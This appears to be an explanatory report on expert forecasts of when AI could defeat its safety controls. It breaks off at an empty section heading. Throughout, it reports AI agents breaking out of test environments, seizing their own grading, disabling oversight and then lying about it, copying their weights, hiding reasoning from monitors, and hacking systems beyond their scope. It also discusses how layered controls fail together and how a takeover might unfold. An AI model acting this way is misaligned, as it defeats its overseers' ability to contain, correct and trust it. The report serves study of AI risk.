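# Expert predictions of when AI could defeat its safety controls, and how to weigh them

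## What exactly is being predicted

Researchers, heads of AI companies and forecasting panels have estimated when AI models will be able to get past the measures people use to contain and supervise them. Their dates range from "within a year" to the second half of the century, and some specialists think nobody can give a date.

The predictions concern general-purpose AI models of the kind behind ChatGPT. Until recently, most people used these models as chatbots, where a mistake was only text on a screen. Developers now also run them as agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, browse the web, write and run code, and operate other software, often while nobody is watching. Safety controls are the measures a developer relies on to stop such a system from doing harm. Developers train some of these into the model, chiefly a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Others are external: filters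 on inputs and outputs, isolation from outside networks (a "sandbox"), monitoring, limits on the agent's permissions, and the ability to shut it down.

The Korea Times, in *AI industry debate*, traced the worry about losing control of AI to the British mathematician Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans. The worry became front-page news in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. By September newspapers were asking whether AI was about to escape human control. That question covers at least five different events, and a forecaster can consistently believe that one of them happened years ago and another will never happen.

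### Five events under one headline

The most familiar way safety controls fail is the jailbreak, in which a person words a request so that the model gives an answer its developer trained it to refuse. Producing the forbidden material is enough to count as a jailbreak, and by that test jailbreaks are routine. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, cites a competition that found over 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI products. But in these cases a person defeats the controls, so the count is poor evidence about what models do when nobody is trying to make them misbehave.

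An agent can also exceed its authorised scope because of a gap in its setup, which this report calls overreach. Nobody asked for what the agent did, but nothing effective prevented it, because an operator forgot to state a limit, granted too broad a permission, or switched a filter off for a test. Evidence that the agent acted outside the scope its operators had set is enough to establish overreach. Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* describes an Australian whose agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system to get him into a full Pilates class and cancelled another customer's reservation in the process. A technology law scholar writing in Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* (2026) saw the year's headline cases similarly, arguing that developers who do not specify what software may do should not be surprised when it tries every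 available route to its goal.

In a strict bypass, the model gets past controls that were switched on, correctly configured and working as designed. This is harder to establish, because investigators would have to show which controls were running, that they covered the action, and that the model got past them without a person steering it. Much of the dispute over the 2026 incidents is about whether any of them met this standard.

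Loss of control is a larger matter, and definitions of it differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review commissioned by governments and guided by more than 100 experts, reserves the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Under this definition, if agents run loose for three days and staff then shut them down, that is a serious incident but not loss of control. It would be loss of control if staff tried to shut them down and found that copies were running on machines they could not reach, or that shutting them down would also take down a power grid.

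Others use "loss of control" more broadly. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, applies it whenever people can't count on being able to steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. The loss doesn't have to be irreversible. In November 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, and gave as his example the computing infrastructure that OpenAI's agents had taken over, as Hindustan Times reported in *‘Significant loss of control’*. The Loss of Control Observatory uses the term even more loosely, and an agent that ignores an instruction can qualify as an incident. Its count passed 1,600 incidents in 2026, according to *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter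 from Banyan Hill. The count comes from public posts on X, so it also grows as more people use agents and complain about them. Russell's remark may therefore be compatible with a forecast of loss of control in 2045, because the two may be using different definitions. The rest of this report uses the narrow definition, which includes whether humans can regain control.

Takeover is the extreme case, in which AI systems decide what happens and humans can no longer stop them. It has happened when governments, armies and companies give orders on the questions that determine humanity's future, and the AI systems' choices prevail anyway. Every takeover is a loss of control, but control can be lost without a takeover. In the *Singapore Consensus*, Bengio and colleagues report a fear among scientists that some systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace", agents that earn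 enough to keep themselves running and spread from machine to machine. Such agents might be impossible to eradicate even if they governed nothing. A forecaster's probability of takeover by 2030 therefore cannot consistently be higher than their probability of loss of control by 2030.

The five do not form a single sequence, because loss of control can happen without a strict bypass. People could release highly autonomous agents on purpose, or gradually hand over decisions until nobody could take them back. The *Singapore Consensus* counts both routes as loss of control, while the *International AI Safety Report* sets the gradual route aside and deals only with systems that actively undermine control. A forecaster may therefore expect a well-built sandbox to hold for decades and still expect loss of control soon, because they think few people will use one.

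### Why the strictness of the controls matters

To learn what a model can do, evaluators often deliberately weaken the controls that would stop it. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that agents in a cyber evaluation had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about defence systems, notes that the testers had deliberately enabled internet access, that the developers' cyber filters were off, and that the agent did not directly escape the secure test environment. Staff noticed unusual data transfers, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. Ten in 122 is a rather alarming rate of overreach, but it is not evidence of how often agents bypass controls in the strict sense, because the relevant barriers were absent by design.

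Suppose an agent faces isolation, a monitor and a permission system, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a thousand attempts. If they share a single weakness, such as one stolen administrator's password that opens all three, they fail together once in ten. Even at one in a thousand per attempt, a thousand independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and developers now run hundreds of agents. A forecast about layered controls therefore depends mostly on whether the layers share weaknesses and how many attempts the agents get, and a test with one layer or none cannot settle either point.

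In 2026, the OpenAI case weakened the assumption that layers of safety controls fail independently. A brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, quoted in the Common Dreams article *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, describes failures "in several layers at once": network isolation, the handling of credentials, monitoring and response. The panel concludes that developers need to combine several layers. A pessimist could also conclude that layers built in a hurry by one organisation tend to fail together. Yet the panel's default interpretation is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and to that extent the layers were not strict to begin with.

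The opinion piece in Eurasia Review adds a time requirement that most headlines leave out. Accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain an AI system's unauthorised actions within the time the task allows. In its hypothetical example, the operator of a military logistics system withdraws the system's authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but a second agent keeps issuing changes through another service until it is too late to cancel them. Control has failed for that operation, whether or not anything in the machine resembled an intention to defy anyone. This would be a reasonable test for a forecaster who wants to predict a strict bypass.

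One objection to such a strict standard is that hardly anyone uses AI agents inside layered isolation, because an agent without a network connection or permissions is not much use. Bengio and colleagues note in the safety report that those who deploy AI may come under pressure to cut back on safeguards that are costly or slow to build. If so, results from lightly guarded tests are a fair guide to ordinary practice, even though they are a bad guide to what the best controls can withstand. It is worth forecasting both when AI could defeat ordinary controls and when it could defeat the best ones, but the two forecasts should be given as separate numbers.

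### Able to, and inclined to

According to the *International AI Safety Report*, loss of control requires both capability (what a model is able to do) and propensity (what it tends to do when it has the chance). It also requires that people have deployed the system somewhere that gives it, or lets it gain, the access to cause harm, a condition that summaries tend to omit. A customer-service chatbot and an agent with access to a cloud computing account may contain the same model, but only the agent could start copies of itself.

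The overall probability is the product of the three factors. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that some model will have the necessary capabilities by 2030, a 25% chance that a model that capable would be inclined to use them against its operators, and a 50% chance that such a model would be running somewhere with enough access. The product is 10%. A second forecaster who agrees on the first figure but puts the others at 5% and 20% gets 0.8%. Their answers differ more than twelvefold even though they agree about how fast AI is improving.

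The capabilities on Bengio and colleagues' list include planning and acting alone over long periods, deceiving people, recognising when they are being tested, evading oversight and making working copies of themselves. In February 2026 they found that current systems showed early signs of these capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. The early signs came mostly from laboratories. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied what the experimenters had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. However, agents lost track of long tasks, and models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks that cloud providers require. Some of the replication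 evidence came from tests of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and developers have released several generations of models since.

The nearest things to an update came in the summer and autumn. In July the *Singapore Consensus* repeated that capabilities remained insufficient, but it cites the February report for this, so it adds no new test. It also points to newer experiments on individual components, such as self-replication and resistance to shutdown, but treats them as early evidence about those components, not as evidence that today's systems could bring about full loss of control. It calls assessing this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". The UN panel's preliminary report, also from July, was blunter about propensity. According to the Kurdish outlet Rudaw, the panel saw "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions.

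*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the 21 September brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives neither a probability nor a date for severe loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that a misaligned goal (one in conflict with what people intended), the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory". His statement goes beyond the February finding about where such behaviour occurs, but it does not overturn the finding about sufficient levels. Bengio also chaired the February report and sits on the steering committee of the *Singapore Consensus*, so the three documents are not independent opinions.

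Propensity is much harder to measure than capability. Evaluators can test for a capability by instructing the model to perform the task. To measure a propensity, they have to observe what the model does without being asked and without any sign that it is being tested, and models have become good at spotting tests. The *Singapore Consensus*, by Bengio and colleagues, mentions that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found one Claude model remarking on the test so often that the results were not reliable evidence of its real behaviour. Capability can also affect propensity. Ordinary mistakes become rarer as a system grows more competent. But the UN panel's brief, in the passages that Common Dreams printed, warns that better planning can strengthen unwanted behaviour if the system's actions serve the wrong goal.

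### Dates, odds and conditions

Forecasters give at least three kinds of date for these events. The first is the earliest date at which the event might happen. The second is the median, which the forecaster thinks is as likely to be too early as too late. The third is a "likely by" date, which is later still and depends on the level of confidence the speaker has in mind, perhaps 80%. If someone gives loss of control a 5% chance by 2028, 50% by 2045 and 80% by 2070, an editor could accurately report this forecast as "as early as 2028", "around 2045" or "likely by 2070". For a panel, the median is the middle answer, with half the members on either side. Some individual forecasts have no median, because someone who thinks loss of control will probably never happen can only give a fifty-fifty date by adding "if it happens at all".

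The shortest timelines tend to be conditional forecasts, which give a probability that holds only if something else is true. The Straits Times reported in *Are we losing control of AI?* that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in September that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months if capabilities kept accelerating without sufficient guardrails. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of takeover close to 50% if people built AI "as fast and as easily as we could". To turn a conditional figure into an overall one, a reader needs the probability of the condition and the risk without it. For example, if the risk is 50% at full speed and 10% otherwise, and full speed is 40% likely, the overall risk is 0.4 × 50% plus 0.6 × 10%, or 26%. People who issue such warnings usually hope to prevent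 the condition from being met, and if they succeed, nobody can score the forecast.

Scoring a forecast also requires a resolution criterion, a written test of whether it came true. Amodei has spoken of a 25% possibility that things go "really, really badly", according to The Straits Times, but that phrase is too vague to test. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, estimated a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade. His forecast has a definite event and a deadline, but it can be scored only if extinction doesn't happen. For a strict bypass, a workable criterion might read: by 31 December 2027, an independent investigator publishes evidence that a model, without human direction, took an action that its isolation, monitoring and permission limits should have prevented, while all of them were running as documented. Even this depends on companies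 letting investigators see the logs.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated odds match results. Of all the events a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance, about 30% happen. Judging calibration requires a long record of predictions, because a single outcome cannot show whether a 10% forecast was right or wrong. Superforecasters have a proven record of accuracy on varied questions, but they earned it mostly on events that resolve within months or a few years, and they cannot practice on AI takeover in the same way.

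### One sentence read five ways

Take a sentence of the sort that filled the papers in autumn 2026: "AI could escape its controls within a year."

If "escape its controls" means a jailbreak, the sentence predicts something that had already happened. Users were getting past trained refusals by the tens of thousands before anyone wrote it. The same is true if it means overreach, as the UK institute's 10 runs alone show. In both cases, the only things left to forecast are how often it will happen and how much damage it will do.

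Whether strict bypass has already happened depends on how it is defined. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio said that OpenAI's agents had "escaped their individual containment". The agents did get out of an isolated environment by exploiting a flaw in another company's software. If beating one working barrier once is enough, someone can argue that strict bypass has already happened. But observers cited by The Korea Times pointed out that people had disabled some guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, and Tondapu, in *Is AI slipping beyond human control?*, lists reduced safeguards, weak boundaries and misconfigured environments among the conditions the companies described. Tondapu runs a software firm and was not an investigator, so his list deserves less weight than the companies' own accounts. If strict bypass means beating a full set of layers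 that are all working, the 2026 cases as described so far do not qualify, and it remains a forecast on which informed people disagree.

If the sentence refers to loss of control, whether it is true depends on the definition. Under the UN panel's wording, or Russell's, it is easy to argue that this has already happened. Under the narrow wording it has not, since OpenAI stopped the activity and the largest review of the evidence found in February that AI lacked the necessary capabilities. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that AI does not seem to have become too capable for humans to control. Anyone who expects loss of control in this narrow sense within a year must expect capability, propensity and opportunity all to reach a level in that time that the review found missing in February. Some serious people do expect this, or at least won't rule it out.

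As a claim about takeover, the sentence is among the most contested in the field. Christiano sees some risk that within the next year a large number of AI agents outside anyone's control will try to bring down a government, and he does not rule out that they would succeed. The Korea Times found no widely accepted estimate of how soon such a catastrophe might happen and no consensus on how likely it is. Much of the remaining difficulty comes from the word "could", which may mean either that models will have the ability or that there is some chance it will happen. The second meaning covers a chance of one in a thousand as well as one in three.

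## The view that it could happen within one to three years

In the autumn of 2026, several people who build or professionally test the most capable AI models gave dates before 2030, some only months away, for loss of control, AI takeover, or the arrival of AI that could cause either. These people are a minority. Mother Jones, which collected some of their starkest statements in November, called the idea that AI could overthrow a government by May 2027 an outlier. It found that even in the small group of nonprofits most worried about AI takeover, the usual view is that the extreme risks are a few years off and that people can still avert them.

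### Forecasts of takeover

Paul Christiano has made the most explicit case for this view. On 9 November he opened the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, by saying there is a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", which he called his most important sentence. Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training technique behind modern chatbots, and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee in September, but he was speaking for himself and not for OpenAI.

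Christiano uses "takeover" in much the same sense as the definition given earlier. In the transcript he published with Wiblin, he says that anyone who wanted to stop the AI systems, including Donald Trump, would have about as much success as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after, but he would still call it a takeover, and a terrible one, if everybody lived. He sees "meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months", though he adds that much of the risk lies further out. BetaKit (2026), reporting on the following evening's lecture, quotes him as saying six to 18 months.

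He put no number on "high risk" because, he said, there is no quantitative model of such an event and no reference class, meaning a set of similar past events whose frequency could serve as a first estimate. Any figure is therefore somebody's subjective opinion. The only odds he gave in the lecture were "something like a coin flip" if people build AI as fast as they can. He hopes for a much lower figure because he doesn't expect development to go at top speed, but he calls the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses.

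He gave more exact figures in September, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, and described both figures as personal judgements. The second and third years account for 11 percentage points of that, or about 5.5 a year, so he expected the yearly risk to rise. In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the coming year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", in an interview that the blogger thezvi quotes.

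This isn't necessarily a big increase from the 4% he gave in September. In terms of ratios, the halfway point between 1% and 10% is about 3%, so 4% would already have been "more like" 10%. He was clearer about the risk if developers go full speed ahead without precautions that would significantly slow them down. He thinks that risk is significantly more than 10% over the year.

None of these figures makes takeover by late 2029 more likely than not. A 15% chance is a high risk when the outcome is the end of human self-government, but rewording "high risk" as "AI will probably take over" would change the forecast. Forecasts can also differ in the event they describe. Mother Jones quotes Christiano as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months there is a disaster that kills very large numbers of people, or that the government is overthrown. A disaster that kills many people could happen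 without any takeover.

### Forecasts of AI that would be able to take over

Most of the other short forecasts concern an earlier step, the arrival of AI with the necessary capabilities. Christiano also told Patel that he sees "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year on the current path, with no slowdown. By superintelligence he roughly means AI systems so much better than humans at almost everything that people would have little chance of competing with or controlling them. Patel summarized this as a system that could overthrow the government, which leaves open whether it would try.

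Christiano thinks people would quite likely lose control at some point in a transition this fast. If "quite likely" means at least one in two, a one-in-three chance of superintelligence gives at least a 17% chance of losing control, which fits his estimate of "significantly more" than 10% at full speed. His numbers are consistent with one another, but they are still guesses.

Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read and gloomy scenario. In November he wrote that it seemed "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, so fast that capabilities rise sharply. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports the group's forecasts for two milestones on the way. All its forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher,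 which could take over AI research, will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that a more general system, able to automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

The group's 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Even if the forecast comes true, working safety controls might still contain a machine that does AI research better than any person. Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's colleagues, went further and wrote that he was very worried humanity "might no longer be in control of our future within 3-12 months", but he gave no odds. Readers at once asked what he meant, and an OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence.

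Ajeya Cotra is on the technical staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Mother Jones reports her saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". That prediction comes from simply extending the trend, and Cotra did not say how likely she thinks the trend is to continue. If AI development goes through this feedback loop, she expects the resulting systems to develop novel weapons quickly and to overpower human civilisation "very easily" in a conflict.

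In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei gave a warning on 12 September about the internet. Press reports differ on the conditions he attached, so his exact wording matters. The essay starts partly from the July attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of agents. Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO issues biggest AI warning yet* quotes his prediction. Given the accelerating pace of development, his "worry" is that in six to 12 months a swarm like that "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", meaning a network of hijacked computers under someone else's remote control. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

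The Korea Times reported that this might happen "unless" companies devoted more time to safeguards, and The Straits Times attached a similar condition. Amodei instead attached the condition about guardrails to a second claim, that the damage would keep increasing from there "if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails". The journalists' reading is understandable, since the whole essay calls for slower development. Taken literally, though, the six-to-12-month claim depends only on capabilities continuing to accelerate and on agents being about as misaligned as they were in July.

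Amodei's warning is therefore less conditional than those reports suggest, but more tentative than the headlines. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, gave only the near end of the range, "as soon as six months from now", and Tom's Guide wrote in its headline that "we're 6–12 months away". Amodei described something he worries a swarm could be capable of, and he gave no probability. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that he agreed about the need to "pace the frontier", without commenting on the date.

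A botnet on that scale would probably fall short of a takeover. It would be a loss of control in the narrow sense only if it were nearly impossible to remove, as the word "persistent" suggests. Even so, Amodei's warning in the September essay was stronger than the one in an essay from earlier in the year. In that earlier essay, Amodei expected biological risks to come next and wrote that serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind", without giving a number of months.

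Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate after whom the Toronto lectures are named, seems to have changed what he tells audiences more than what he predicts. He had been saying that AI might become smarter than people within 10 years. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) quotes him as saying, two days after Christiano's first lecture, that according to Christiano "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months". He said he found this terrifying and would tell European leaders so at their summit in Dublin that Friday. A social media post that spread with a clip of his remarks claimed Christiano had "convinced him".

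In those remarks, Hinton repeated Christiano's 18-month forecast without adopting it as his own, so their statements amount to one forecast, not two independent ones. Hinton's own figure is a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, with no date. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such figures is "really just making a wild guess".

### Reports from inside the laboratories

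In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates told her that the gap between what the best systems can do and what people can control is widening, and that recent advances had made the models "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests". One researcher said that if companies build models smarter than their makers, those models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and many current schemes for controlling them will stop working.

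These sources may offer the strongest evidence for a short horizon, because they know about models that outsiders cannot test, but their evidence is hard to use. Readers cannot tell how many of them have run a containment test themselves. The phrase "difficult, if not impossible" could describe a model that staff contained with some effort or one that got out. The sources gave no date or odds. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. According to Mills, the internal models have not yet far surpassed humans in virtually every field.

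In the replies that Mills printed, neither company disputed the description. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work is still ahead, and that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

### The forecasts side by side

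| Who and when | Event | Horizon | Odds | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September | Catastrophic loss of control | One year; three years | 4%; 15% | None reported |
| Christiano, lecture, November | Takeover | Three years; six to 12 months | "High risk"; "meaningful risk" | Allows for realistic policy responses |
| Christiano, same lecture | Takeover | None given | About 50% | People build AI as fast and easily as they can |
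| Christiano, Patel interview, November | Superintelligence | One year | About one in three | No slowdown |
| Christiano, same interview | Severe risk from AI, chiefly loss of control | One year | "More like" 10% than 1% | Significantly above 10% at full speed without precautions |
| Amodei, September | Swarm able to take over the internet with a botnet | Six to 12 months | None given | Capabilities keep accelerating; misalignment as in July |
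| Kokotajlo, November | Intelligence explosion | During 2027 | "Seems like" it will happen | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 | Likely | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | Before 2028 | 35–65% | As above, by implication |
| Lifland, November | Humanity no longer in control of its future | Three to 12 months | None given | None stated |
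| Cotra, November | Extreme superintelligence | One year | None given | Some current evidence extends without adjustment |
| Hinton, November | AI smarter than people | About 10 years; repeats Christiano's 18 months | "Might" | None stated |
| Unnamed laboratory sources, November | Models that people struggle to contain in tests | Already happening | None given | None stated |

Only Christiano and the AI Futures Project give numerical odds by date, and the Project's odds are for a capability. Nobody in the table forecasts a strict bypass. But Christiano describes a route to takeover in which agents would have to defeat their controls well before they could defeat a government. Anyone who accepts his odds of takeover by that route should therefore consider a strict bypass at least as likely over the same period.

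Amodei's forecast period ends in September 2027, and the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher runs to the end of that year. If neither event has happened by then, either the shortest of these timelines was wrong or developers slowed down, and it may be hard to tell which.

### The argument behind the dates

The forecasters differ about events and months, but they rely on much the same reasoning. Christiano's lectures contain every step of it:

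1. AI capabilities are rising fast.
2. AI is speeding up its own development, so the next gains could come faster still.
3. Training rewards high scores, including scores that a model gets by cheating.
4. The known fixes for this are partial.
5. So models may outgrow their controls before anyone can show that the controls hold.

Christiano bases his view of how fast AI is progressing partly on a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The benchmark consists of jobs that take freelance workers about 10 hours. A year ago, AI systems completed fewer than 2% of these jobs acceptably. In November, Christiano put the figure at around 40%, according to Infobae. He also claims that AI advanced mathematics more in October 2026 than in the entire previous decade. He accepts that progress must eventually slow but sees "really no evidence" that it will do so in the next four years.

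He then asks what would happen if machine learning, the field that produces AI, had a month like that. According to BetaKit, he told the audience that machine learning is a lot like mathematics and could see similar gains, although it is "messier" and more limited by computing power. A mathematician can check a proof on paper, but testing an idea for training a better model usually means paying for an experiment. Still, AI companies are investing heavily in automating this kind of research. Mother Jones also questions the overall trend, because recent gains came alongside huge infusions of money and computing power that may not continue.

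The evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own development is mixed. METR's November report put Anthropic's pace at very roughly twice that of previous years, mostly because of AI, while OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure. A speed-up matters to the argument because it leaves people less time for checking. Suppose a thorough safety evaluation takes three months. At double the old pace, six months' worth of progress would happen during the evaluation. If AI achieved 10 years of progress in one, a possibility Christiano raised with Patel, two and a half years' worth would happen, and the evaluators would be reporting on a model several generations out of date.

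The claim about cheating is based on how reinforcement learning works. A model attempts a task, a grader (usually another piece of software) scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour that earned a high score more likely next time. The grader only approximates what the developer wants. If a model gets full marks by tampering with the test and nobody notices, training strengthens the tampering. Developers penalise the cheating they catch, but undetected cheating still earns a high score. According to the summary in Christiano and Wiblin's transcript, models sometimes respond to the penalties by cheating "more cleverly".

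To explain how this could lead to takeover, Christiano uses the July incident, in which agents broke into Hugging Face for information about their test and ended up controlling the computers that ran it. He thinks a takeover attempt would follow almost the same course. An agent that has seized control of its own grading keeps its high score only until people correct the grading, so if it is capable enough and still pursuing the score, it has a reason to stop them. This doesn't require malice or a love of power. Hinton made a related point when he introduced the lectures, saying that "being intelligent and wanting what we want are two very different things".

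thezvi largely shares Christiano's alarm but sees several ways the sequence might stop. The AI might get its reward and do nothing more with the machines it had captured. It might hold back because of the risks, or people might notice while they could still easily reverse the damage. He suspects that many people don't believe an incident like July's could grow until recovery was impossible. This seems right, and the two camps probably differ more over this than over any benchmark.

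Christiano calls the existing fixes "promising but partial". One is to have models write out their reasoning for monitors to read, but Mills's sources say that some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the monitor. Another is to inspect the inside of the model. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Amodei admitting that "we still only understand a tiny fraction" of what goes on there.

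Stopping could also be difficult. Christiano worries that if a company held back a dangerous model, someone might steal it or the techniques for building it, because security at the leading laboratories is too weak. thezvi points out that the company would then be racing a thief less able to take precautions, which would make further delay harder to justify. Shutting down systems already in wide use would require the agreement of many people who depend on them, and capable AI systems might disrupt efforts to reach that agreement.

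Christiano also expects large parts of AI development to become "extremely hard" for humans to follow, so that people will have to rely on AI systems to measure and review other AI systems. A developer's assurance that the controls work would then depend on the same kind of systems whose safety is in question. The five steps support the conclusion that people could soon be unable to tell whether their controls work. This is a serious problem, but controls that people can't check may still hold. To predict a takeover, Christiano also has to claim that some capable model will attempt one and succeed. He spends much of his second lecture on how it could succeed, discussing hacking, persuasion, robots and new weapons.

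### Where its holders think it is weakest

By their own account, the weakest premise is that AI will keep speeding up its own development. Christiano said he had raised his probability of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds over the previous two months, based on what he called low-confidence data, and he complained that the companies hold the key information. Cotra used the word "naively" for the one-year extrapolation and said the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

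Others who take the short horizon seriously have doubts about the same point. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than Kokotajlo's group does. He thinks humanity could realistically pass a point of no return that year but probably won't, and he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

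If the speed-up fades, the argument still holds, but with a later date. Capabilities would keep rising at roughly the older rate, training would still reward undetected cheating, and developers would have more years to find better fixes. Christiano's three-year claim is more robust than his six-to-12-month claim because it could still be right after a year or so of disappointing progress.

There is less direct evidence that AI would go from cheating on a test to overpowering people, and the forecasters say much less about how likely that is. Christiano concedes that, unlike agents attempting a takeover, the agents in the July incident did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. If the same is true of more capable models, faster progress would not produce a takeover by this route in 2027 or later.

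## The view that it is many years or decades away

Surveys of AI researchers and panels of forecasters mostly give later dates than Christiano or Kokotajlo's group do. In the latest results from two of the largest series, the middle forecast for AI that outperforms people at almost all their work is 2042 in one and 2050 in the other. The organisers did not ask when AI could defeat its controls, and changes in the wording of their questions moved the answers by decades.

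### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The panel regularly surveys AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers and economists, along with some 1,400 members of the public and about 60 superforecasters, most of whom qualified through tournaments on world politics. Panelists explain their reasoning as well as giving numbers. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, so their answers reflect much more thought than most polls get.

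In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It used a demanding definition, under which a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it happens by then, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

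Headlines tend to leave out this condition. Multiplying the conditional estimates by the 80% gives an overall chance of AGI of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. On these figures, AGI becomes more likely than not only in the late 2050s.

Panelists were forecasting when more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, and experts could easily argue about that for years after AGI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble before with questions about other people's opinions. A commenter on its *Introducing LEAP* thanks it for revising that post and its first report after an error involving a question that asked panelists to predict what the panel would say.

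In May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about harm from AI. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 62% chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gives 70%. Assuming such an event happens, both groups give a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. For the experts, that makes the overall chance about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

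The panelists also considered a far larger catastrophe, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They answered separately for two scenarios. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while with rapid progress it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

| Median expert's odds of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
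|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel differs from Christiano more in these odds than in its AGI date. Even in the rapid world, where AI becomes about as capable by 2030 as the short-horizon forecasters fear, the median expert gives catastrophe a 5% chance by 2050. Christiano's September figure was 15% for a catastrophic loss of control within three years. Some of the gap comes from the definitions, because AI could take over without killing one person in ten. But the panel's experts would probably disagree with Christiano even if they expected AGI in 2030, because most of them also doubt that very capable AI would lead to mass death.

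### The AI Impacts surveys

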